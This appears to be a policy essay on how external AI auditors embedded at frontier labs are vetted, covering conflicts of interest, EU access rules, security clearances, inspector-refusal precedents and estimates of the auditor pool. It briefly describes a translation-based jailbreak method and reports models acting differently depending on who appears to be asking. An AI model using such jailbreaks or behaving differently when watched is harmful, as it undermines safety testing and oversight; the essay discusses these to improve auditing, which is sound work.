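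Bak-Coleman finds several other gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It also lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could close most of these gaps by redrafting the standard, but evaluators would still want to be invited back wherever the audited company issues the invitations.

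*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself.

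METR's record is better than its incentives would suggest, since it found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and told the public about them. Apollo also complained openly about OpenAI during its pilot. But both did so while AI companies were competing to look open, and it's hard to know how an auditor would behave if a company became less welcoming.

### A government

Governments know things about foreign intelligence services that companies don't, and they can order a company to give outsiders access. The European Union has two laws under which a public authority chooses or approves those outsiders.

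Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. They apply to the national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the platform is established, which for many American platforms is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they need the data and can meet the security and confidentiality requirements of the particular request. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

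If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only if it doesn't have the data or if handing the data over would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. The platform cannot object to the choice of researcher. If the regulator later finds that a researcher no longer qualifies, it can end the access, but must let the researcher respond first.

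The other law is the AI Act, which lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model when the documents its AI Office has demanded are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. Some may come from a scientific panel that advises the office. Under the panel's rules, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, its experts should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the Commission should pay them adequately. The independence requirement goes further than Anthropic's criteria, which concern only the company under evaluation. An expert with a consulting contract at Google could meet Anthropic's criteria for auditing Anthropic, but would probably not meet the panel's requirement.

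A developer might still object that the European Commission is not neutral, because it regulates and can fine these companies, most of which are American. The developer could refuse an expert and risk the fine, or take its case to the EU's courts, but it can't simply end the expert's access as it could with an auditor it had invited.

The European approach to voluntary audits is still at an early stage. The AI Office has been developing independence and qualification requirements for external evaluators, according to a European Commission notice about an earlier workshop. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a further workshop, on embedded evaluators, for January 2027. The Commission asks who could grade these evaluators and suggests the AI Office as one possibility. It also asks how work done under a confidentiality agreement should count towards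 an evaluator's track record. An auditor who has done years of confidential work for OpenAI may have little evidence to show a regulator unless the regulator is allowed to read that work.

The United States would have more trouble making a federal agency a neutral gatekeeper. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says two Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it predicts more partisan influence on them as a result. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

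The White House has shown little interest in choosing auditors directly. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reported that it preferred the industry to police itself, and quoted an official who said the top companies needed to agree on what they wanted. But Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House task force on the accord. The Director also issues the guidelines for security clearances, so the government could draw on an existing vetting scheme if it wanted one.

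### When a security check becomes a test of opinion

According to the same Axios report, some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the top AI companies. The report said critics also singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and its donors have paid for much of the research on that risk.

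Curi reports, among other ties, that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that their research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to judge the models.

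Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader case against the AI Evaluator Forum and its 12 member organisations. He argues that, with a few exceptions, the members grew out of the same pool of effective altruist money, and he finds the same names on several boards. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at a charity, Longview Philanthropy.

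These complaints mix up money, relationships and beliefs. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety research, were early investors in Anthropic. An evaluator whose donor owns part of the company under audit has a conflict of interest, and readers should know about it. Marriage to an AI company's board member is also a conflict, whatever either spouse thinks about AI. But the belief that AI is dangerous is an opinion, and many people hold it without being paid by anyone.

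The critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. An evaluator with friends and funders in the industry might go easy on a company, while one who expects catastrophe might exaggerate a test's findings. An evaluator could have both biases, but that wouldn't make the report balanced.

Officials who vet auditors for security can end up judging their opinions without intending to. They apply broad criteria such as reliability and judgement, and they don't give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Suppose an evaluator has signed an open letter calling for slower AI development. The official vetting them knows that some leakers, such as Edward Snowden, acted on principle, and sees that the evaluator has principles about AI, so refusing seems prudent. If officials across the field reason this way, they screen out its most motivated auditors, and nobody outside can see the pattern because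 the reasons are secret.

Vetting can count a person's part in a policy dispute against them, including in fields with real secrets to protect. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The board that heard his case found him loyal, but its reasons for doubt included his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed. The commission based its decision on his character and associations. In 2022 the Department of Energy vacated that decision because the process had been flawed.

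Politicians can also revoke clearances as punishment. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, the former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. An auditing organisation that depended on cleared staff could lose all its access because the president objected to one employee.

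Companies can do the same with less publicity. A firm that does not want to admit a critic can call the critic a confidentiality risk, and may believe it.

One protection is to base the rules on interests and conduct. Criteria such as "holds shares in the company" or "broke a confidentiality agreement in the last five years" apply equally whatever a person thinks about AI, unlike "has links to effective altruism". Strong opinions may still affect how someone reads an ambiguous result, but there are better remedies than exclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to admit several organisations with different viewpoints and let them say where they disagree. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the questions and measures before the results are known, and checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also suggest having lead auditors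 sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

### An independent accrediting body

Brundage and colleagues propose that a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" decide which auditors can be trusted. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would set standards, accredit auditors, check the quality of their work and withdraw credentials. It could also fine auditors or refer serious violations for enforcement. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries, which it would need to do to hire people who understand frontier models.

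The proposal includes defences against capture. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on the board. Funding would come from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove board members, so that no single administration controlled the board.

The accrediting body could catch poor work mainly by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Accreditation would come in tiers, with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work in limited roles.

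Accreditation would also help enforce confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues want confidentiality duties backed by professional sanctions as well as contracts. An auditor who passed one developer's training methods to another could then lose the right to audit anyone. That would worry a career auditor more than a lawsuit from one client, but it would do little to deter a spy, who doesn't depend on a career in auditing.

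The proposal has its own conflict of interest. Its listed contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would regulate, and existing auditors could gain from standards that their own methods already meet. Being listed doesn't mean that a person or their employer endorses every part of the proposal.

The PCAOB's history suggests that a body like this helps but needs oversight itself. In 2018 prosecutors charged former PCAOB staff and senior people at the accounting firm KPMG over a scheme in which the firm obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Two decades after the PCAOB was set up, its inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, although the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors tend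 to pick riskier ones.

Accreditation does little to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. In financial auditing, a listed company still hires its own auditor from among the registered firms. Similarly, if ten organisations held an AI auditing credential, OpenAI could choose the most lenient one. Standard contract terms, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, would stop it from seeking out auditors that accept weaker conditions, but it could still pick one it expected to be lenient.

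### A body that assigns the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them directly. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee to support auditors, including new entrants to the market. When one of these companies needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor instead of letting the company choose.

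Others have proposed parts of the same arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an independently managed industry fund, which would also ease antitrust worries about competitors pooling money. To qualify, assessors would need a record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* gives nine criteria for deciding who should build the tests, and recommends accreditation and a broker between evaluators and companies.

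The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

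The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from assignment alone. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than judgments about whether a model is deceptive. Still, both groups drew auditors from the same pool of firms, which suggests that who hires an auditor matters more than the auditor's character.

Like an industry association, the clearinghouse couldn't stop a developer from leaving over an auditor it disliked, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer such as the government required the developer to stay. As a federal body, the clearinghouse would also be open to the partisan influence that its proponents describe. It could assign friendly auditors to the president's allies, or exclude organisations because of their donors' politics.

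### Inspectors that the inspected party can refuse

A company's strongest objection to an assigned auditor is that somebody else would decide who enters its offices. Arms control treaties have dealt with the same objection from governments with military secrets to protect. They let an inspected state refuse particular inspectors but make it hard to refuse inspection.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty body's secretariat sends each state a list of inspectors with their nationality, rank, qualifications and experience. Any inspector the state doesn't reject within 30 days of acknowledging the list counts as accepted. The state can object to an accepted inspector later, but the objection takes 30 days to come into effect, and once the state has been notified of an inspection, it can't have anyone removed from that team.

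The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its standard safeguards agreement gives states more freedom. The table compares these rules with the Digital Services Act and with Transluce's terms at OpenAI. A dash means the published terms do not settle the point.

| Regime | What the inspected party may refuse | Time limit | Reasons | Check on refusals |
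|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any named inspector, but not after notice of an inspection | 30 days; silence accepts | Optional | The director-general can refer refusals that hamper the work to the Executive Council |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | Any named inspector, before or after acceptance | 30 days to answer a proposal | Not required | Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board of Governors |
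| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | The data requested, but not the researcher | 15 days | Two permitted grounds, with an alternative | The regulator decides within 15 days |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Any embedded person | — | Screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | Transluce can take disputes over its conditions to executives and the board's safety committee |

Iran has shown how a state can use its right to reject IAEA inspectors. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who, according to the agency, made up about a third of its most experienced core group for Iran and included experts in uranium enrichment. Iran said it was acting within its rights and responding to political pressure from Western governments. The IAEA's director general called the move disproportionate and unprecedented, but the agency could not reinstate the inspectors.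 An AI company with the same right could accept most evaluators and refuse the one who understands its training methods.

Inspected parties sometimes have good grounds to object to their inspectors. Iraq complained in the 1990s that UN weapons inspectors were spying for the United States, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq was also hiding a great deal from the inspectors, so it could have been right about the spying and still have used the complaint to obstruct them.

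### What would a fair veto look like?

A company veto over evaluators can do harm even if the company rarely uses it. Evaluators know that the company will see their names before the next project, so a person who has written one harsh report may soften the second, and a manager at an auditing organisation may quietly leave a known critic off the list. In either case the company has refused no one, so there is nothing to complain about. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for protection against retaliation over unflattering conclusions, including retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding, but an evaluator whom the company never approves would find retaliation hard to prove.

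The company replies that it needs a reason to trust an auditor. It can't check a stranger's foreign contacts, and if that stranger copies the model's weights, a later court ruling can't undo the copying. It also can't be expected to wait for proof of spying, it argues, because a competent spy leaves very little evidence.

The disagreement is largely about whether the evaluator or the company should bear the burden of proof. A veto requires the evaluator to satisfy the company, while a right to object requires the company to make a case against the evaluator. The burden could depend on how much access the evaluator would have. A black-box tester can't copy the model, so the company should have to justify a refusal. If the evaluator could reach the weights, it's reasonable for doubts to count against them, provided someone other than the company decides whether those doubts have been settled.

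To meet both concerns, a rule might require auditing organisations to submit a list of staff well before any particular audit. A company then couldn't time a refusal to an awkward investigation, and vetting for the most sensitive roles could be finished in advance. The company would have a fixed period to object, perhaps the treaty's 30 days, and silence would count as consent. It could object only on stated grounds: shares in the company or a rival, recent work for a competitor, a past breach of confidentiality, false answers during vetting, or a specific security concern. Criticism of the company, political views and the source of an evaluator's past grants would not be valid grounds, though a donor's current stake in an AI company might be.

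An evaluator who disagreed could appeal to somebody the company doesn't control. A clearinghouse or accrediting body could hear appeals if one existed. Until then, the contract could name an arbitrator. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick independent mediation for disputes about access, so that they don't delay the audit. If the company's evidence came from an intelligence agency, the arbitrator might have to read it without showing it to the evaluator, which is unfair to the evaluator but better than nobody reading it. The rest of the team would start work during the appeal.

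A company's refusals of proposed auditors should also be made public. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a small precedent. A state that demands a surprise inspection of another may send an observer, and if the inspected state turns the observer away, the inspectors record this in their final report. An AI auditor could publish how many people it proposed, how many the company refused and on which grounds, without naming them. Where a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do when a client limits their work. Auditors could do the same when a company refuses people. If OpenAI turned down every specialist in deception, for example, the report could conclude that the company's claims about deception were unverified.

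It would be difficult to decide whether to trust one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. If Apollo hired one and put them forward for its pilot, OpenAI could object by citing an alleged breach of confidentiality, which is one of the permitted grounds. The researcher could answer that dealing with outside safety groups was part of the job. With a plain veto, OpenAI could reject the researcher without explanation, whereas an arbitrator hearing an appeal would have to examine what the researcher shared and which rule, if any, that broke.

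The scheme has drawbacks. In a field of a few dozen people, a published count of refusals may let colleagues guess who was refused, and a refusal on security grounds could affect the rest of someone's career. Companies could also learn to present their dislike of an auditor as a security concern, although this would be harder to do repeatedly in front of the same arbitrator. A company that had invited its auditors voluntarily could still cancel the whole audit if it lost an appeal, so the auditor would need the right to announce the cancellation.

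## How far would vetting shrink the pool of auditors?

Any rule about who may refuse an auditor depends on how many other auditors are available. There is no register of qualified people, so the pool's size has to be estimated from staff lists.

### How many auditors are there?

In late November 2026 METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leaders and policy team. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI has had far fewer. Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio and the other specialist evaluators are mostly small. If they employ another 50 to 100 technical people in total, the whole field has perhaps 200 to 300. About half of those work for governments, and many of the others build tools or write papers. A company looking for private embedded evaluators is probably choosing from about 100 people.

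Only a few outside auditors have worked inside a developer. Anthropic has brought in six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Those six are almost a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. METR has also agreed to a pilot at OpenAI, and Apollo Research is sending six people there.

If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted a permanent team of six, they would need 36 evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of continuous presence and compare it to that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. They accept that too few organisations can do the work and that evaluators may have to give up other research, but they expect demand to enlarge the field over time.

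At least for METR, money isn't the main cause of the shortage. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a CNBC report summarised by the jobs site Simplify. METR (2026) reported in June that it had hired from top PhD programmes and given permanent jobs to some of its contractors. Even so, METR said in a job advertisement that many of its plans depended on running far more evaluations than it ever had.

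Headcounts also don't show gaps in expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A team with many biologists still can't audit how a company builds its reinforcement learning environments if nobody on the team understands that work.

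### Citizenship and residence

Normally only citizens can get a US security clearance. In rare cases the government gives a non-citizen with unusual expertise limited access, up to the Secret level. The UK puts more weight on residence and usually expects about five years in the country for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting.

These rules would exclude many AI researchers. Among leading researchers at US institutions who had papers accepted at a major AI conference in 2022, about 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some who studied abroad have since become US citizens, so the figures overstate the loss, but a citizens-only rule could still remove a third or more of the people with the right skills. METR recruits from this group and offered to sponsor a work visa in its advertisement for an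 infrastructure engineer (METR, 2026).

US law generally forbids auditing organisations from preferring citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many green-card holders, unless a law or government contract requires it. A request from a client such as OpenAI would not be enough to justify hiring only citizens.

### Do export controls keep foreign auditors out?

Export controls can restrict foreign auditors even when nobody asks for a clearance. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to people on work visas but not to green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum.

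Whether a foreign auditor needs a licence depends on the technology and on the auditor's nationality. Much commercial technology needs a licence only for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, while some advanced chip technology needs one for many more. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it said it would not enforce the rule. The department can also write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product, so a company can't assume that last year's licence requirements still apply.

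A black-box tester usually sees only the model's answers, not the technology behind them, although an answer about weapons design might itself contain controlled information. Someone who reads training code or copies weights is much more likely to need an export licence. If an evaluator in London opens the same files remotely, that is an ordinary export to the UK.

AI companies already have to run export-control checks on the many foreign engineers they employ. They could put an embedded evaluator through the same process, so export controls should exclude far fewer people than requiring a security clearance would. However, an auditor from China or an embargoed country might wait months for a licence or never get one.

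### Money and past jobs

Evaluators can usually meet Anthropic's rule against owning equity in the company they audit by selling their shares, though former employees of a private company may have to wait for a chance to sell.

Rules about an organisation's income could exclude many more people, because the main evaluators disagree about who should pay them. METR refuses funding from frontier companies and donations from their employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing that the companies provide. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. A ban on company fees would therefore conflict with Apollo's approach, and a ban on donors with stakes in AI companies would affect much of the AI Evaluator Forum.

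METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, uses a looser test. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman doubts that the sector as a whole would pass, and suggests imagining the same network of donors and staff around an oil company. If he is right, a strict funding rule would leave almost no auditors until new funders appeared.

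Past employment is harder to deal with because it often goes with expertise. Charnock and colleagues say that judging whether today's alignment methods will work on stronger models takes expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. Many people with that expertise gained it at a frontier company. Gyges would apply something like the accountants' standard, which would generally treat having lived with or dated someone at the audited company as a conflict. That could disqualify some of the best candidates, because many people in the field know each other from Berkeley.

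A narrower rule would bar people only from auditing their former employers. A researcher who left Anthropic could still audit the other five signatories of the accord, but someone who had worked at three of the six could audit only the remaining three.

Cooling-off periods after an audit may also put people off, because evaluators who accept one temporarily give up some of the best-paid jobs in the field. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strong enough restrictions, embedded evaluators might take fewer secrets to competitors than employees do, since employees can often move directly to a competitor. But California, where METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a job. Courts might be more willing to enforce an agreement between OpenAI and an auditing organisation than one that binds the evaluator personally.

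### Willingness to sign

No survey shows how many AI researchers would accept a clearance investigation, or the lifelong government review of their writing that comes with handling compartmented intelligence. Thousands of scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories live with such rules, so some people with technical talent are willing to accept them.

But many people choose AI auditing because they want to tell the public what they find. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped that condition for former staff. One case can't show how many auditors would refuse clearance, but Kokotajlo was a researcher worried about AI risk, much like the people who now apply to METR and Apollo. Someone who would give up that much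 money to stay free to criticise one company is unlikely to let a government review their writing for life.

### Small organisations and universities

The government pays for contractors' clearance investigations. The employer pays for almost everything else, including a security officer, secure rooms and the salaries of people who can't yet start the work they were hired for. A researcher earning $250,000 who waited eight months with nothing else to do would cost their employer about $167,000. In practice they would do other research, but a group of five people has less of it to offer than METR does.

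Universities have a different problem, because many restrict secret research on campus. Stanford, for example, generally refuses projects whose sponsors require secrecy. MIT does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, away from the main campus.

Confidentiality terms can also make a university lose its export-law exemption for "fundamental research", meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. A sponsor can briefly review the work for its own secrets without ending the exemption, but a right to block publication may end it. A professor who signed OpenAI's 2025 terms, which require written approval, might therefore need to check whether foreign students could still work on the project. Most professors would find it easier to study a public model.

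### The wait for a clearance

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor took 243 days on average in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to ClearanceJobs: 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. An initial Secret clearance took 197 days. For the first quarter, ClearanceJobs (2026) had reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but those figures covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so we can't tell from them how much the wait has grown.

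Other official figures are much lower because they cover less of the process. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 57 days for a Top Secret case and 44 for a Secret one, again for the fastest 90 per cent, but counts only the investigation. *DCSA Processing Times*, Jones's recruiter's guide to the competing figures, puts the whole process for Top Secret at 205 days across government. The underlying data have also been poor. Congress's audit office, GAO, found errors in 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed, and about a third were wrong by 20 per cent or more.

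Even with a 20 per cent error, the wait would be far longer than most audits. A Top Secret clearance would take nearly six times as long as Transluce's upcoming six-week visit to OpenAI and twice as long as Apollo's four-month pilot. To start work on 1 December with a new clearance, an evaluator facing the average wait would have had to apply at the beginning of April, five months before Amodei called for embedded evaluators.

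Clearance delays matter most after an incident. METR and Redwood Research were inside OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. If investigators had first needed Top Secret clearance, they would have arrived around March 2027.

Model releases also come faster than clearances. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 186 days later, with three other models in between. Someone who applied for a Secret clearance on 22 May, and waited as long as applicants now do, would not have been cleared in time for any of these releases.

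A clearance lasts beyond one audit, so a standing group of cleared auditors would avoid most of these delays. It would also make surprise visits possible, which Charnock and colleagues consider hard to arrange if the company must vet each visitor first. But ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop a clearance holder from moving to a new programme, and that employers have no reliable estimate of how long an alert takes to resolve.

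A company's own checks can be much quicker. Transluce's visit to OpenAI was due to start about three weeks after it was announced, although OpenAI may have begun screening Transluce's staff before the announcement.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people are qualified to work as embedded evaluators, and companies require a full clearance and apply strict independence rules. The percentages below are illustrative guesses. They exclude the wait for clearance because it delays people without necessarily ruling them out.

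Multiplying the five shares gives 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.214, or about 21 people. The last two columns change one filter at a time and hold the others constant.

| Filter | Share who pass | People left | Final pool without this filter | Final pool if the share varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship or residence | 60% | 60 | 36 | 14 at 40%, 29 at 80% |
| Willingness to accept investigation and review | 75% | 45 | 29 | 14 at 50%, 26 at 90% |
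| Financial ties | 85% | 38 | 25 | 18 at 70%, 24 at 95% |
| Past employment | 80% | 31 | 27 | 16 at 60%, 25 at 95% |
| Employer can bear the cost | 70% | 21 | 31 | 12 at 40%, 28 at 90% |

Of the filters, the citizenship rule is the strictest, so dropping it would help most. Even then, the 36 people left would only just fill six permanent teams of six, with no replacements for anyone who left or fell ill. The cost filter matters about as much as citizenship over the ranges assumed here and is the easiest to fix with money. Doubling the number of qualified people to 200 would leave about 43, more than removing any single filter would.

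If companies did their own checks and excluded people only for financial ties or past employment, 68 would remain. Most of the loss therefore comes from the requirements that a clearance adds.

The multiplication assumes that the filters are independent. They probably aren't, since a foreign academic may fail on citizenship, willingness to sign and the university's costs. If everyone who fails another filter also fails the citizenship rule, 60 remain. If almost nobody fails more than one filter, the five filters could exclude all 100. The figure of 21 is best read as a middle case.

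Vetting could remove every auditor in a small specialism, even if others remained in the pool. Suppose only three of the 100 people understand a particular subject, such as how models manipulate users, and each has a 21 per cent chance of passing every filter. The chance that none of them passes is 0.79 cubed, or about 49 per cent. If they faced only the company's checks, it would be about 3 per cent.

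### Who would drop out first?

A citizenship rule would first exclude foreign researchers, and auditors would lose some languages as a result. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University showed in 2023 that GPT-4 answered harmful requests far more often when they were translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several such languages succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. The researchers found this flaw using Google Translate, but auditors need native speakers to judge whether a model is giving dangerous medical advice in Zulu or spreading a local ethnic slur.

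Academics would drop out mainly because of their universities' rules and their need to publish. People who study discrimination, child safety or the effects of chatbots on mental health would have trouble getting clearances, because government agencies sponsor them for jobs that need classified information, and that work rarely does. Critics of the companies or the government may be rejected, as some fear, but many would refuse to sign confidentiality agreements.

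Defence contractors would make up a larger share of the remaining pool. US industry has roughly 984,000 people enrolled in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs, and some large contractors, such as the consultancy Booz Allen, already test AI systems. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure performance and neglect questions such as how often models introduce software vulnerabilities. Contractors like this could add something that existing evaluators lack, but they depend on government contracts and have less reason to ask whether a model misleads lonely teenagers or helps the government watch its own citizens.

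The make-up of the pool might affect test results. According to Krywko, Transluce found in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. The models were more cautious and reasoned for longer when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, and auditors can disguise their identity in a prompt, but a team of only former lab staff might be less likely to think of doing so.

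### Keeping more people in

The best argument for vetting is that it might enlarge the pool in practice. If a company refuses to show its weights to anyone it hasn't checked, 100 unvetted experts can't do that work, so having 21 vetted ones is a clear gain. The argument is much weaker for black-box testing, because companies already let auditors do it without such checks.

Allied governments could recognise each other's clearances. The US and UK already do so for many official visits, and an AI company could accept British vetting as evidence even for work that involves no classified information. This would help Apollo's London staff but not a researcher from India or China. If mutual recognition raised the share passing the citizenship filter from 60 to 70 per cent, the final pool would grow only from 21 to 25.

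Paying for sponsorship would do more to enlarge the pool. A government agency or industry fund could cover the security staff, secure rooms and waiting time that small groups can't afford. If that raised the share who pass the cost filter to 95 per cent, the pool would grow to 29. An agency would still need a legitimate reason to sponsor each person, and auditors who relied on the funding would have an incentive to please the funder.

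Tiered vetting would shrink the pool of auditors the least. Under a scheme like Just Security's, only people who could copy model weights would go through anything like a security clearance, so companies could keep foreign researchers, academics and specialists in social harms on most audits.

Mixed teams apply the same idea within one audit. If two members of each six-person team need the highest level of vetting, six companies would need 12 people from the pool of 21 and another 24 who need to pass only the company's checks. Under the assumptions above, 68 people pass those checks, including the 21, so all six teams could be filled with 32 people left over.

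Members of a mixed team cannot always share their findings with one another, however. A fully vetted member who finds that the weights are poorly protected may be able to tell colleagues only that there is a problem. Unless the lead auditor is also fully vetted, they would then be signing a conclusion without having read the evidence. But if the lead must always be fully vetted, the 21 people would get most of the senior posts and choose which questions everyone else worked on. As a partial remedy, uncleared specialists could write the tests and decide in advance what result would count as a failure, so that the vetted members only had to run the tests and report the outcome.

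## Can tighter security do some of the work of vetting?

In the worked example above, a full clearance and strict independence rules cut 100 qualified auditors to about 21. Better security could keep some of the others in the pool. If an auditor has no way to copy a model's weights, the company has less reason to investigate that person's debts and foreign contacts. How far this works depends on what the company wants to protect, because some secrets are much easier to secure than others.

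### The auditors' own rules

A tester who works remotely holds the developer's secrets on the tester's own systems, so the developer depends on how carefully the tester's organisation handles them. In an account dated 17 February 2026, METR said it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only one project team may see. The levels cover METR's relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding, as well as its access to models. Staff put the level in the names of Slack channels and documents so that nobody has to remember it.

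METR applies its strictest security level to non-public models. Each one gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which the researchers on the project use even among themselves. Only they can send prompts to the model or read its answers, and they keep the project's testing code in a private copy. These restrictions also limit the damage if an intruder or a dishonest employee gets into METR's systems.

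METR does some vetting of its own, through background and reference checks during hiring. It then trains each recruit one to one, with live mock questioning on sensitive subjects. The training covers mistakes that a clearance investigation would not look for. For example, the name of a calendar event may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. If staff openly confirm that they have no access to one model, refusing to comment on the next suggests that they do have access to it. Staff may say publicly that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but only official METR statements may say that no company has anything close to a given capability. Staff log their slips and near misses, and review what went wrong.

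METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification. Under SOC 2, a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an independent accountant examines an organisation's security controls and, if the organisation wishes, its controls in areas such as confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. METR's certification is therefore good evidence that it had a rule such as allowing logins only from approved devices, but not that everyone followed the rule all year. A developer can't learn from either type of report whether a particular evaluator is honest.

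Apollo Research's rules, published in November 2025, give every new project the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify it. Apollo shows sensitive material to as few people as practical, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. At the time, Apollo was still working towards a SOC 2 Type II report and certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

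### The cyber tests of summer 2026

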